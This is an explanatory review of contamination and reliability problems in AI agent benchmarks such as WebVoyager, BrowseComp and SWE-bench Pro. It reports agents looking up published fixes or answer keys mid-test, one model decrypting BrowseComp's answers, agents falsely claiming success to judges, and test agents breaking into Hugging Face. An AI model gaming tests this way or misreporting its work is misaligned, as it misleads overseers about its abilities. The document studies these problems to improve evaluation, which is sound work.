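*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 643 tasks on 15 real websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. The agent looks at screenshots and can click, type and scroll for at most 15 steps. In one task, it had to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon, and it found $30.99. A model that had memorised this figure would fail as soon as Amazon changed the price.

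The team called an answer "golden" if they could list every acceptable response and expected the list to stay correct in the short term. Only 22.3% of the tasks have golden answers. The others are open-ended, have too many acceptable answers to list, or depend on information that changes, such as air fares. Changing answers are harder to leak or memorise than stable ones, but they are also harder to grade because the builder can't write a lasting answer key.

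*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) uses 466 questions chosen to have stable answers. The questions are simple for people but require several skills, such as web browsing and reading images. In 2023, people answered 92% of them correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly. The team published the questions but withheld the answers to 300.

Some questions limit the effect of changes to the web. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reproduces one that asks how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon, using the shortest distance given on the Moon's Wikipedia page. The answer is rounded to the nearest thousand hours, so a small edit to the page is unlikely to change it. Another question refers to the 2022 version of Wikipedia. Even when answers are fixed, the same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the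 next, partly because it relies on live search results.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, questioned the scores of around 90% that developers had reported on WebVoyager. They built a simple agent that only searched Google and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a similar sample from their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites.

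For the main test, the researchers started each agent on the relevant website and told it not to use Google Search. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the four other agents completed about 30% each. These scores are lower than those on WebVoyager, but the new tasks cover more websites and have fewer shortcuts, and people judged the results, so the drop doesn't show that agents had memorised the older tasks.

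### How tasks expire

Online-Mind2Web builds on Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of website tasks. Xue and colleagues checked 650 of the older tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated record of the correct steps. Some websites had changed their structure or removed a feature required for the task. The team kept 167 of the original tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones.

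If tasks had expired at a steady rate over about two years, the yearly loss would have been 27% (1 − √0.53), or about 80 tasks in the first year for a set of 300. A live test would probably lose fewer, because an agent may still be able to complete a task whose recorded steps are out of date. Xue and colleagues promise to replace any expired task with one of similar difficulty.

Expired tasks lower scores if nobody removes them. If an agent completes a share p of the working tasks, and a share x of all tasks has become impossible, then

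observed score = p(1 − x)

Suppose an agent completes 60% of the tasks when the benchmark is new. A year later, a fifth of the tasks have become impossible, and a better agent completes 70% of the rest. It scores only 56% overall and looks worse than the old one. The builder can avoid this by checking every task before each round or by rerunning the old agent alongside the new one.

Websites also try to keep automated visitors out, often with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web both leave out sites protected this way, but a site can add a CAPTCHA after the benchmark's release. An agent then fails for a reason unrelated to its ability, and if the site blocks only some agents, their ranking may change too. WebVoyager does, however, treat pop-ups, advertisements and constant updates as part of the test, since a useful agent must cope with them.

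All this makes results from different dates hard to compare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 independent evaluations on Online-Mind2Web. The best score was 42.3%, for GPT-5 with agent software called SeeAct, while Operator had earlier scored 61.3%. These scores don't show that GPT-5, the newer model, is worse at using websites, because the agent software was different, and the judging and the websites may have been too.

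Live tests can also be expensive. In the same evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% for $1,577 with one kind of agent software and 36.7% for $246 with another. With 300 tasks, the 3.3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Judging answers without a key

When a live task has no lasting answer key, a person or another model has to decide whether the agent succeeded. WebVoyager used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to judge each attempt from the task, the agent's response and its last few screenshots. GPT-4V's verdicts matched human judgements 85.3% of the time. When Xue and colleagues applied the same method to newer agents, with GPT-4o as the judge, agreement averaged only 73.9%. A major cause was that the judge accepted false claims in the agents' final responses about what they had done.

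Xue and colleagues designed a judge that ignores the agent's final response. It first lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then selects the relevant screenshots and uses them, along with the record of the agent's actions, to decide whether the agent met every requirement. When run on OpenAI's o4-mini, the judge agreed with people 85.7% of the time.

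At that rate, the judge's verdict still differs from people's on about 43 of the 300 tasks. These errors cancel out in the final score if the judge wrongly passes as many tasks as it wrongly fails. If they all go in one direction, the score is off by about 14 points. The o4-mini judge scored all six agents lower than people did, but by different amounts, and a version using GPT-4o scored them all higher. Operator led Claude Computer Use 3.7 by 5.0 points when people judged, by 11.0 with the o4-mini judge and by 12.1 with the GPT-4o version. For two agents with similar scores, the choice of judge may therefore affect the gap more than their difference in ability does.

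### Frozen copies of the web

Copying the websites can make a web test repeatable. Mind2Web stored only the pages on a recorded path, so agents could not leave that path. WebArena runs whole websites on the tester's own machines, so every agent sees the same pages and can explore them freely. But modern websites are hard to replicate in full, so tests of this kind cover few sites.

Fixed pages don't guarantee correct grading either. Xue and colleagues cite a study that compared WebArena's official rules with human judgements of the same attempts. Human judges found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 55.1% of its tasks and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. Under the official rules, the figures were 30.8% and 29.5%, which reduced Claude's lead from almost 22 points to about one.

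*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure facts online, to use a fixed collection of 100,195 documents instead of the live web. To build the collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for missing pages. The researchers also added related pages that didn't answer the questions, to keep the search difficult.

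Of the original 1,266 questions, 830 remained. The team dropped 124 because o3 failed to provide evidence for them and another 137 because some of the necessary pages couldn't be downloaded. The students' checks removed 175 more. The removed questions may be harder than the others, since their answers were difficult to document even when already known. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

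With a fixed collection of documents, researchers can change the search tool and leave everything else the same. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a newer method that compares meanings. The same change raised Claude Opus 4's score from 15.5% to 36.1%. On the live web, companies often use different search tools for their agents, so a higher score may reflect a better search tool rather than a better model.

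The drawback of a frozen test is that models can learn it. A developer can train an agent on an exact copy of WebArena's websites until it knows where everything is, or train a model on the questions, answers and documents in a fixed collection. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose BrowseComp's questions and answers. It also considers BrowseComp-Plus's collection small for a realistic search, and introduces a test that uses English Wikipedia as a larger collection. An agent can answer the test's 232 questions from Wikipedia, but the questions still come from BrowseComp.

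Other builders let models search the live web but write new questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses facts from the previous 90 days. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, every model tested scored below 2% without search. With search, they scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people found the two tests about equally hard. The gap suggests memory helped the models on BrowseComp. But recent facts may also appear on fewer pages, and the models all used a single search service, which may cover new pages poorly.

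Experts write and check LiveBrowseComp's questions, so adding new ones is expensive. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) automates the work. One AI agent writes questions from new information on the web, a second discards sources that are unreliable or too widely known, and a third looks for shortcuts in the reasoning. The first set has 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Leading models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them.

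### Actions that affect other people

A test on real websites can't safely include everything a useful agent might do. If an agent buys a flight, the test's builder has to pay for it or cancel it, and do so again for every model and every repeated run. A review or message from an agent may mislead the person who reads it. *AIOS* (2024) notes that GAIA deliberately leaves out uploading files and posting comments. WebVoyager leaves out websites that require a login, which rules out most tasks involving a user's own email, bank account or orders.

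A good score on these benchmarks is thus mainly evidence that an agent can find information and navigate public pages. It gives little evidence of whether the agent would notice that it was about to pay twice or send a private document to the wrong person. A replica site can include such actions, because an order in a simulated shop has no real effect and the tester can reset the site afterwards.

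*Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's report that agents' searches left traces online, which later agents could find. Repeated testing can therefore make the web a less independent source of evidence, even if no agent deliberately posts anything.

### Finding the answer during the test

Finding answers online can undermine a test, even if its questions are new and many models failed them during filtering. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST calls this "solution contamination". Its definition covers information that the evaluator didn't mean to provide and that an agent wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates.

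Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI measured the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) by recording every source that three Perplexity search agents retrieved. On about 3.4% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an agent found a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. Third parties had posted some of these copies with the answers and without access restrictions. In one case, an agent replaced its own answer with the posted one.

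These questions could have been easier than the others, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Because they make up so little of the exam, this would lower the overall score by half a point at most. NIST summarises the result as a 15% drop in performance without mentioning that it applies only to these questions.

Han and colleagues checked only for copies on Hugging Face, although answers also appear elsewhere. They found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a link to the site. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked more widely and found that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the pages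 can't have raised its score much.

The answers an agent finds depend on where it searches. The search agent Valyu found no answers to the same 100 questions, possibly because it relies on restricted sources such as PubMed, a medical research database. It found answers to 78% of questions on PubMedQA, which are drawn from articles in that database.

Wang and colleagues studied another agent, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical benchmarks. They separated three kinds of leak: a search result that points to a benchmark, a page that contains the question's text or background, and a page that contains both question and answer. Only the third kind was consistently associated with higher accuracy. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answers to about 24% of the questions online. Without those questions, its score would have been 84.7% instead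 of 87.3%.

The largest inflation they report is 4%, for biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the difference between the agent's scores on all 149 questions and on the 77 with no leak of any kind. But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points to its score. The rest of the difference may be due to easier questions or chance.

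CAISI used a model to search the records of its agent tests and had people confirm the cases it reports. On Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, GPT-5 found a published solution three times and o3 once. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 found a later version of the code twice, and the four other models never did. Models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded. CAISI warns that its search may have missed some cases.

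BrowseComp is particularly exposed to leaked answers because its tasks require an agent to search the web. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a case in which the model recognised the test and obtained its encrypted answers. Anthropic found 11 answers that a group of Opus 4.6 agents had reached in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still solved eight, and the corrected score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 such answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved five of those questions on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

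### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Coding tests built from old public projects are especially vulnerable to agents looking up the answers, because the fixes were published long ago. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a 2026 audit at Cursor of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro's public tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. A second model reviewed each problem statement and the full record of the attempt, without knowing whether the solution had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where the agent had retrieved the fix.

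Most of these fixes came from the public web. A smaller number came from the project's own history, which the test files included by mistake. Cursor then reran the benchmark with that history hidden and internet access limited to sites needed to install software. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

With open access, the agent scored 87.1%, or about 637 solved tasks, and it retrieved the published fix for about 400 (63%) of them. It must have been able to solve most of those 400 without the fix, because it still solved about 534 tasks when access was restricted. If it had been unable to solve any of the 400 itself, its restricted score would have been only about 32%. Like memory, answer retrieval raises a score only on items that the model would otherwise fail. Here, open access let the agent solve about half of the 27% of tasks that it otherwise failed.

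Faulty tasks may explain part of the gain, because a published fix supplies the details that a broken task's description leaves out. OpenAI's reviewing agents counted 531 sound tasks in this set, so the unrestricted model must have passed at least 106 that they considered broken. In the restricted test, the model solved about as many tasks as the agents considered sound, although some of those it solved may have been broken.

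The 14.1-point drop only approximates the effect of answer retrieval. The restrictions also cut the agent off from documentation and other legitimate help, which would make the drop too large. But Jain describes the internet block as a best effort, so the agent may still have been able to reach some answers. The results also depend on the instructions. The model tried to find answers more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

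Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a coding model, Composer, that competes with Anthropic's, and it prefers tests on private code such as its own CursorBench. But Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Cursor also tested models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark with several programming languages.

| Model and effort setting | Standard access | Restricted access | Drop (points) |
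|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 ranks third of these six models and Opus 4.6 last with standard access, but they swap places when access is restricted. Newer Claude models lost more from the restriction than older ones, but the GPT models showed no such trend. Most gaps between neighbouring models are small enough to be partly due to chance.

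A separate test supports the finding that Opus 4.6 gained little. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hid the project history and blocked GitHub, which hosts the original projects. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly above the 53.4% Anthropic reported, although the agent software was different. Morph's earlier report that the same model found 21 solutions in 100 tasks doesn't contradict this, since finding a fix doesn't raise a model's score if it could have written the fix itself.

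### Blocking the answers

The AI company Poolside noticed the problem when its own model improved too quickly. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the model's SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%. That score would have topped the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but the model's scores on other benchmarks hadn't risen in the same way. The agent had found the solutions in project histories that the test files should not have contained. Its training rewarded it for passing tests by any method, so copying a fix earned the same reward as writing one.

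The same mistake can mislead outsiders. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The model attracted a lot of attention before a developer found that it had been reading existing solutions from the project history.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the history, which is a simple repair. Blocking the web is harder. When Poolside tried blocking GitHub, it found that some tasks needed the site to install software, and agents also looked for solutions elsewhere. Some tasks need other websites too, such as one that begins with downloading a video. CAIS warns that its restrictions may not stop more capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face. In an August report, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, linked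 the attack mainly to learning how the scorer worked.

Poolside also added an instruction not to use published solutions. In early tests, the agent tried to find them less often but didn't stop entirely. Making the rule explicit also lets testers fairly mark copied answers as wrong. To detect copying, Poolside is developing model-based judges that read the record of each attempt. These judges can detect only the methods they were designed to look for, so people still have to review samples.

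A tester who finds a copied answer must decide how to score it. Marking it wrong is quick but assumes that the model couldn't have solved the item itself. In Anthropic's second attempts, Opus 4.6 still solved eight of 11 questions, which shows that this assumption is often false. Running the item again without the leak gives a fairer result, but it takes longer and works only if the tester has found every copy of the answer.

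### When looking things up is part of the job

One objection to restricting access is that people look things up too. A programmer who finds an existing fix for the same fault has no good reason to write it again. Adams and colleagues call web search a vital ability and argue that a test without it no longer resembles the way people use agents. In their example, an agent studied a published program for a related problem while working on its own task. It didn't copy the program directly, and they don't think such research can simply be dismissed as cheating.

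This is a good reason to test agents with internet access, but not every score from such a test is evidence of problem-solving. An agent that copies a published fix has shown that it can find one, but not that it could repair a new fault in a company's private software, where no fix is available. Jain accepts that some tests should allow broad access, and asks testers to decide what they want to measure and to report the conditions. Readers would learn more from two scores, one with open access and one with restricted access, than from either alone.

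CAISI's definition helps with unclear cases because it depends on what information would be available in real use. On a coding task, a model may read a library's documentation, as any programmer could, but not the later fix for the bug it is asked to solve, which didn't exist when the original programmer faced the problem. Under this definition, a model can invalidate a result without breaking any rule it was given. NIST also points out that open access is unfair to models that solve the task as intended, since they may score lower than models that copy.

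Copying an answer key is also a poor test of research skill. Specialists have disputed many of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam. When the key to a question is wrong, an agent that copies it scores higher on that question than one that works out the right answer from the scientific literature.

Han and colleagues recommend tests of finding information, such as BrowseComp, over general knowledge exams for agents built mainly for research. Builders of problem-solving tests can leave the internet open if the problem is new and nobody has published a solution. Tasks on private code can meet this condition, as can forecasting questions whose outcomes are still unknown. The agent can then use documentation and earlier work as a person would, but it still has to solve the problem itself.

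## Coverage and lifespan compared

Angulo and colleagues divide contamination into five routes. The training data may contain the test item itself, the source its writer used, the later outcome it asks about, or many examples of the same pattern. The model may also pick up the answer during the test. They argue that withholding a test set closes only the first route. This is true of questions written from public sources, such as published case reports, but a test on code that was never public also closes the second route, because the source is hidden too.

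The table compares the three defences when a builder uses each one alone.

| | Private items or code | Adversarial filtering | New items and live environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks stopped | Public copies of the items, and of their source if it was never public | Answers that the filter models already knew | Items newer than the training cutoff; on live sites, memorised answers that have since changed |
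| Leaks remaining | Developers' logs, owners and sponsors, tuning to the format, lucky scores from repeated tests | Any leak after publication, and items that only other models memorised | Later training on published rounds, familiar patterns, answers found online |
| What it can cover | Work whose owners give permission | Questions that certain models failed | Fields that keep producing checkable material; on live sites, harmless actions on public pages |
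| Who can check the result | The builder and any auditor it admits | Anyone | Anyone, once a round is public; on live sites, only until the page changes |
| Repeatability | Good while the items stay fixed, but only for the builder | Good | Good within a round, weak between rounds, poor on live sites |
| Running cost | Licences or expert writers, controlled runs, replacements | High at the start, low afterwards | New items, checks and reruns of old models in every round |
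| What ends its life | Models solve it, or too many parties have seen it | Models solve it, or copies enter training data | Updates stop, or tasks expire faster than the builder replaces them |

Some kinds of work, such as repairing a bank's old payment system, are missing from all three columns. The bank is unlikely to license the code, nobody will submit its faults as exam questions, and the repairs never appear on GitHub.

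Whether a model finds answers during a test depends more on how the test is run than on the benchmark, so Angulo and colleagues want testers to record the conditions with every score. Two outside coders examined 41 documents for them, including developers' reports and evaluation papers, and found none that addressed all five routes. The coders often disagreed about how to apply the categories, so their findings give only a rough picture of current practice.

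### Sixty benchmarks on one scale

Akhtar and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on lifespan, although they measured each benchmark only once. They collected candidate benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and from widely cited papers. They kept 60 text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and recent results for several models. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and five best scores.

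Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

Here n is the number of items. S is close to 1 when the gap between the two models is small compared with its standard error, SE. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

Suppose the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth 0.86.

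| Items (n) | √n | SE | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 0.103 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.046 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

The same two scores give high saturation on the small test and moderate saturation on the large one.

The formula uses √n where an ordinary standard error would use n. The benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues didn't want size alone to make the largest tests look unsaturated. But using √n makes the errors far larger. With n, the 400-item test would have an index of about 0.05, which counts as low. When they recalculated the index with n for all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their category. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more dependable than any count of saturated ones.

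The categories also fit poorly with the paper's other rule, which treats the leading models as alike if the gap is within 1.96 standard errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best model led the fifth by 11.4 points, or 1.23 of the enlarged standard errors. The models are therefore alike under the rule, yet the paper gives the exam an index of 0.22 and describes it as separating them well. With an ordinary standard error, the gap is nearly nine times the error, and the description is clearly right.

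By the paper's count, 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated, including 14 that are very highly saturated. The share rises from 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend isn't statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included the other features, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

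Several popular explanations for saturation had less support. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open answers. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were 16 months older on average. The number of citations no longer predicted saturation once the researchers took age into account. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the crowdsourced group was older, so the effects of expert authorship and age are hard to separate.

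The link the study found between test size and saturation follows partly from the formula. In the worked example, S falls from 0.86 to 0.47 only because n increases. Larger tests do measure small differences more precisely, but the study would have found some link even if they had no other advantage.

The index also doesn't account for how close scores are to 100%. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from the stagnation described in the first section. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 even though its leading models scored about 79%, so a better model could still score much higher.

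### Do private tests last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise builders not to rely on hidden tests alone to prevent saturation. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Because 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, four benchmarks picked at random would have a 6.5% chance of including none of those 29. Even if no private benchmark had been highly saturated, the result would therefore have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Akhtar and colleagues also compared index values, which carry more information than a yes or no, but four values are still very few.

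Builders of private tests usually promise protection from leaks, which the study didn't measure. A test can stay secret and still become saturated, as when five excellent models all score 95% on it.

A leak can make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose five equally good models each score 80% on a 500-item test, which gives a saturation index of 1. If the test leaks to one of them and its score rises to 90%, the index drops to 0.41. The benchmark now seems to separate the models better, but the gap comes only from one model's exposure to the test.

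*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how leaks and real progress together shrink a test's useful evidence to the items that are still hard and that no model has seen. For example, if every leading model can solve 400 of 500 items and another 40 have leaked, only 60 are left to compare them. A model that solves half of those 60 has a margin of error of about ±13 points on them. The published score still covers all 500 items, so its margin of error looks much smaller.

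### Four score histories

Scores on all kinds of benchmark have risen quickly, but the tests and the testing conditions have changed as well.

| Benchmark | Earlier result | Later result | Changes to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 23.3% (September 2025) | 80.3% (eight months later) | Looser run limits; some tests removed in February 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% (best of the main filter models, 2025) | 40.4% (Gemini 3 Pro, published 2026) | Corrected edition, on which Gemini 3 Pro scores 48.2% |
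| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 8 of 48 problems (GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model) | 18 of 48 problems (GPT-5.4 Pro, a 2026 model) | Corrected edition in June 2026 |
| LiveBench | Average down about 1.2% over two updates (2024) | Best model at about 79% (Akhtar and colleagues' snapshot) | New questions; growth from 18 tasks to 21 |

The 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI reported in its audit, is the largest and the hardest to interpret. When Deng and colleagues released the benchmark in September 2025, GPT-5 had the top score of 23.3%. The current leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 41.8%. Since the model is the same, better testing conditions probably account for most of the 18.5-point gain. Later runs have looser limits on turns and cost, and the newer entry uses GPT-5's high effort setting. Deng and colleagues also removed some unit tests in February 2026. A few of these required the year to be 2025,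 so correct solutions would have started failing on January 1, 2026.

Looking up answers may explain another large part of the rise. In Cursor's audit, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points when it couldn't read the project history or browse freely. If the model that scored 80.3% gained as much from that access, its restricted score would be about 66%. That is 24 points above GPT-5's later result, so ability and memorized answers together would explain fewer than half of the 57 points. This estimate is rough, partly because GPT-5 may have looked up some answers too. Memorization is the hardest part to measure because the original code changes are public and the models may have trained on them.

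Some of the improvement is real. In CAIS's restricted test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15 points higher than GPT-5 did in its later result, although the agent software was different.

The most recent scores are the least comparable. The best result on Scale Labs' public leaderboard is 61.5%, while OpenAI cites 80.3%. Morph found in September 2026 that many newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, had no standardised entry on the original public set. Any scores for these models come from their developers, who choose the agent software and the limits.

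The early scores on Humanity's Last Exam come from the models used to filter its questions, so they are too low to be a fair starting point. Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher on the corrected edition, with no change in the model. Search could explain only a little of the rise from 8.0% to 40.4%, because most results on the exam don't involve it. Much of the rise is therefore likely to come from better models, with an unknown share from public questions entering training data.

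FrontierMath Tier 4 gives stronger evidence of ability. Its problems are mostly unpublished, so there is little for a model to memorise or find online. OpenAI had access to some of them, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the ones it didn't have. The rise from GPT-5 Pro's score may also be larger than it looks, because GPT-5 Pro's eight problems include any it solved in either of two runs, and a single run would probably have produced fewer.

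The corrected edition of June 2026 starts a new series of scores. A model can score higher with the repaired answer key without having improved, so joining the new scores to the earlier ones would make the repairs look like progress.

LiveBench scores from different versions are not directly comparable because the tasks get harder. A score of 79% on a recent version could represent more ability than the same score in 2024.

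New questions don't prevent saturation either. LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding contest problems, has an index of 0.77, and Akhtar and colleagues' figures for it imply a best score of about 92%. If models can solve most contest problems of one kind, new problems of that kind won't distinguish between them for long.

### Combining the defences

A builder can keep items private, replace some of them on a schedule and publish each batch after retiring it. This protects items while they count towards the score and lets outsiders see them eventually. Truong and colleagues also expect that changing the items will make tuning less worthwhile, because a developer can't predict exactly what a model will score.

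Reviewers can also use retired items to estimate the quality of the hidden ones. Suppose a builder publishes 75 of a benchmark's 600 items. If outside reviewers find that 30% of the 75 are broken, the rate among similar hidden items is probably about 20% to 40%. The builder can then correct past scores, although buyers may already have relied on them.

Publishing a batch of test items can also reveal leaks. Before publication, a model should score about the same on the batch as on hidden items of the same difficulty. If later models score much higher on the published batch than on the hidden items, they have probably trained on it. The builder can only detect this by continuing to test models on the batch after retiring it.

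The disadvantage is that every published batch shows developers what the remaining items look like. Developers can train on that batch, or on thousands of imitations, and raise their scores on the hidden items without having seen them. Publication may also be impossible, because a company that would license its code for a private test may refuse if the code would become public two years later.

Truong and colleagues would also hide the scoring rule, because a developer can tune a model to a known rule. This conflicts with their call for a public design. A reader who doesn't know how a benchmark combines its results can't tell whether a higher total means better work or just a different mix of strengths. Hiding the rule would also achieve little for a coding test with a simple pass rate.

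Filtering can be combined with other methods. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions and kept some private, while Dynabench had people write new questions to defeat the latest models. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that tests like Dynabench resist saturation, but Dynabench isn't among their 60 benchmarks, so their data don't directly support this.

### Publishing a test without its text

In a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Al-Lawati and colleagues propose an alternative to secrecy. The builder would publish the keys and values that one model stores when it reads each question, instead of the text that ordinary training needs. The release would also include the model's internal state at the last token, taken from the layer before the final one. Another model could start its answer from this data.

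Al-Lawati and colleagues keep the questions hidden and make the numbers usable by other models. They also require that a model give roughly the same answers from the numbers as from the text.

For the translation, the builder would encode the test with a widely used "anchor" model. Other developers would use the parameters of the anchor and their own model to calculate a conversion, which they could reuse for every test encoded with that anchor. For the longer term, the paper proposes a common format that describes each text by its similarity to a few hundred shared examples. The evidence for both methods comes from related techniques, such as joining the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. It is not yet known whether a whole benchmark would still work after translation.

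The paper answers several objections. Researchers have recovered text from stored keys and values, but mainly in models with an older form of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to each other. Scrambling the numbers or adding noise could make recovery harder. Outsiders couldn't read the questions, so the builder would have to show that models score the same on encoded and ordinary versions of existing tests. Translation errors could also build up over a long answer.

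Storage is a practical limit. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 100,000 tokens of questions take up 50 gigabytes. The paper reduces this to 350 megabytes by discarding 99.3% of the data. It cites work in which such heavy compression had only a small effect, but the setting it says maintains performance is milder and keeps 12% of the data, or 6 gigabytes. Al-Lawati and colleagues' conference poster puts the total for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, at about 3.7 gigabytes.

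Two other problems seem more serious. A model can continue from the stored numbers with any text, including a request to repeat the question. If the numbers preserve enough of a question for a good answer, they probably preserve enough for a recognisable copy, unless the compression happens to remove the wording but keep the meaning.

A developer could also train on the test without recovering the text, because the answers are public. The calculation a model uses to write its own answer also gives the probability it assigns to the official one, and the developer could adjust the model to raise that probability. The method might keep a crawler from collecting usable questions by accident, but it wouldn't prevent deliberate training on them.

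The method also leaves out much of what recent benchmarks test. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that it suits single questions but fits poorly with conversations and agents, whose actions change what they see next. An agent on SWE-bench Pro opens files, runs tests and reads the results, and nobody can encode all of that in advance.

### A design for two years of coding tests

A public institute tracking for two years how well AI agents program would need scores that are comparable across quarters and tasks that stay out of training data. The history of SWE-bench Pro's public set shows how soon a fixed public test develops problems. A refreshed public set would be cheaper and easier to check, but its fixes would be on GitHub, and each round would be safe only for models trained before it. Adversarial filtering would tie the results to the weaknesses of the first quarter's models and remove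 the routine jobs that make up much of a programmer's work.

Private code with scheduled replacements suits this purpose best. The institute could start with 15 tasks from each of 40 codebases (600 tasks in total) and replace five codebases every quarter. For a model that solves half the tasks, the margin of error would be about ±6 points, assuming, as before, a correlation of 0.1 between results on tasks from the same codebase. Comparisons between models on the same tasks would be more precise.

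The tasks should range from small repairs to changes across many files. Otherwise the best agents might solve nearly all of them from the start, as they did with Snowflake's SnowPR. The institute can sort tasks by the size of the original change, which doesn't depend on which tasks models fail. It should keep the same mix of sizes every quarter.

To compare quarters, the institute needs a reference model that won't change. An openly available model on its own machines is safer than a hosted one, which the developer may update or withdraw. Suppose the reference model solves 50% of the tasks in the first quarter and 44% in the last, and a new model solves 70% in the last. The later tasks seem harder, and the log-odds from the section on refreshed benchmarks allow a correction:

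ln(0.70/0.30) + ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.44/0.56) = 0.85 + 0 + 0.24 = 1.09

This corresponds to a score of about 75% on the first quarter's tasks. The correction assumes the change in difficulty affects both models equally, and it has its own margin of error.

Every run should use the same agent software, time limit and budget, with no project history and no general internet access. If improved agent software comes out during the two years, the institute can run old and new models with both versions for one quarter to tell how much of a gain comes from the software.

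Developers of hosted models would still see the tasks during each test. In any quarter after the first, 75 tasks would be new to them and 525 would be older, so a model trained on logged tasks should score higher on the older ones. But because the new tasks would be few and come from only five codebases, the gap would have to reach about 19 points to be distinguishable from chance. The institute would need to combine results from several quarters to detect a smaller gap.

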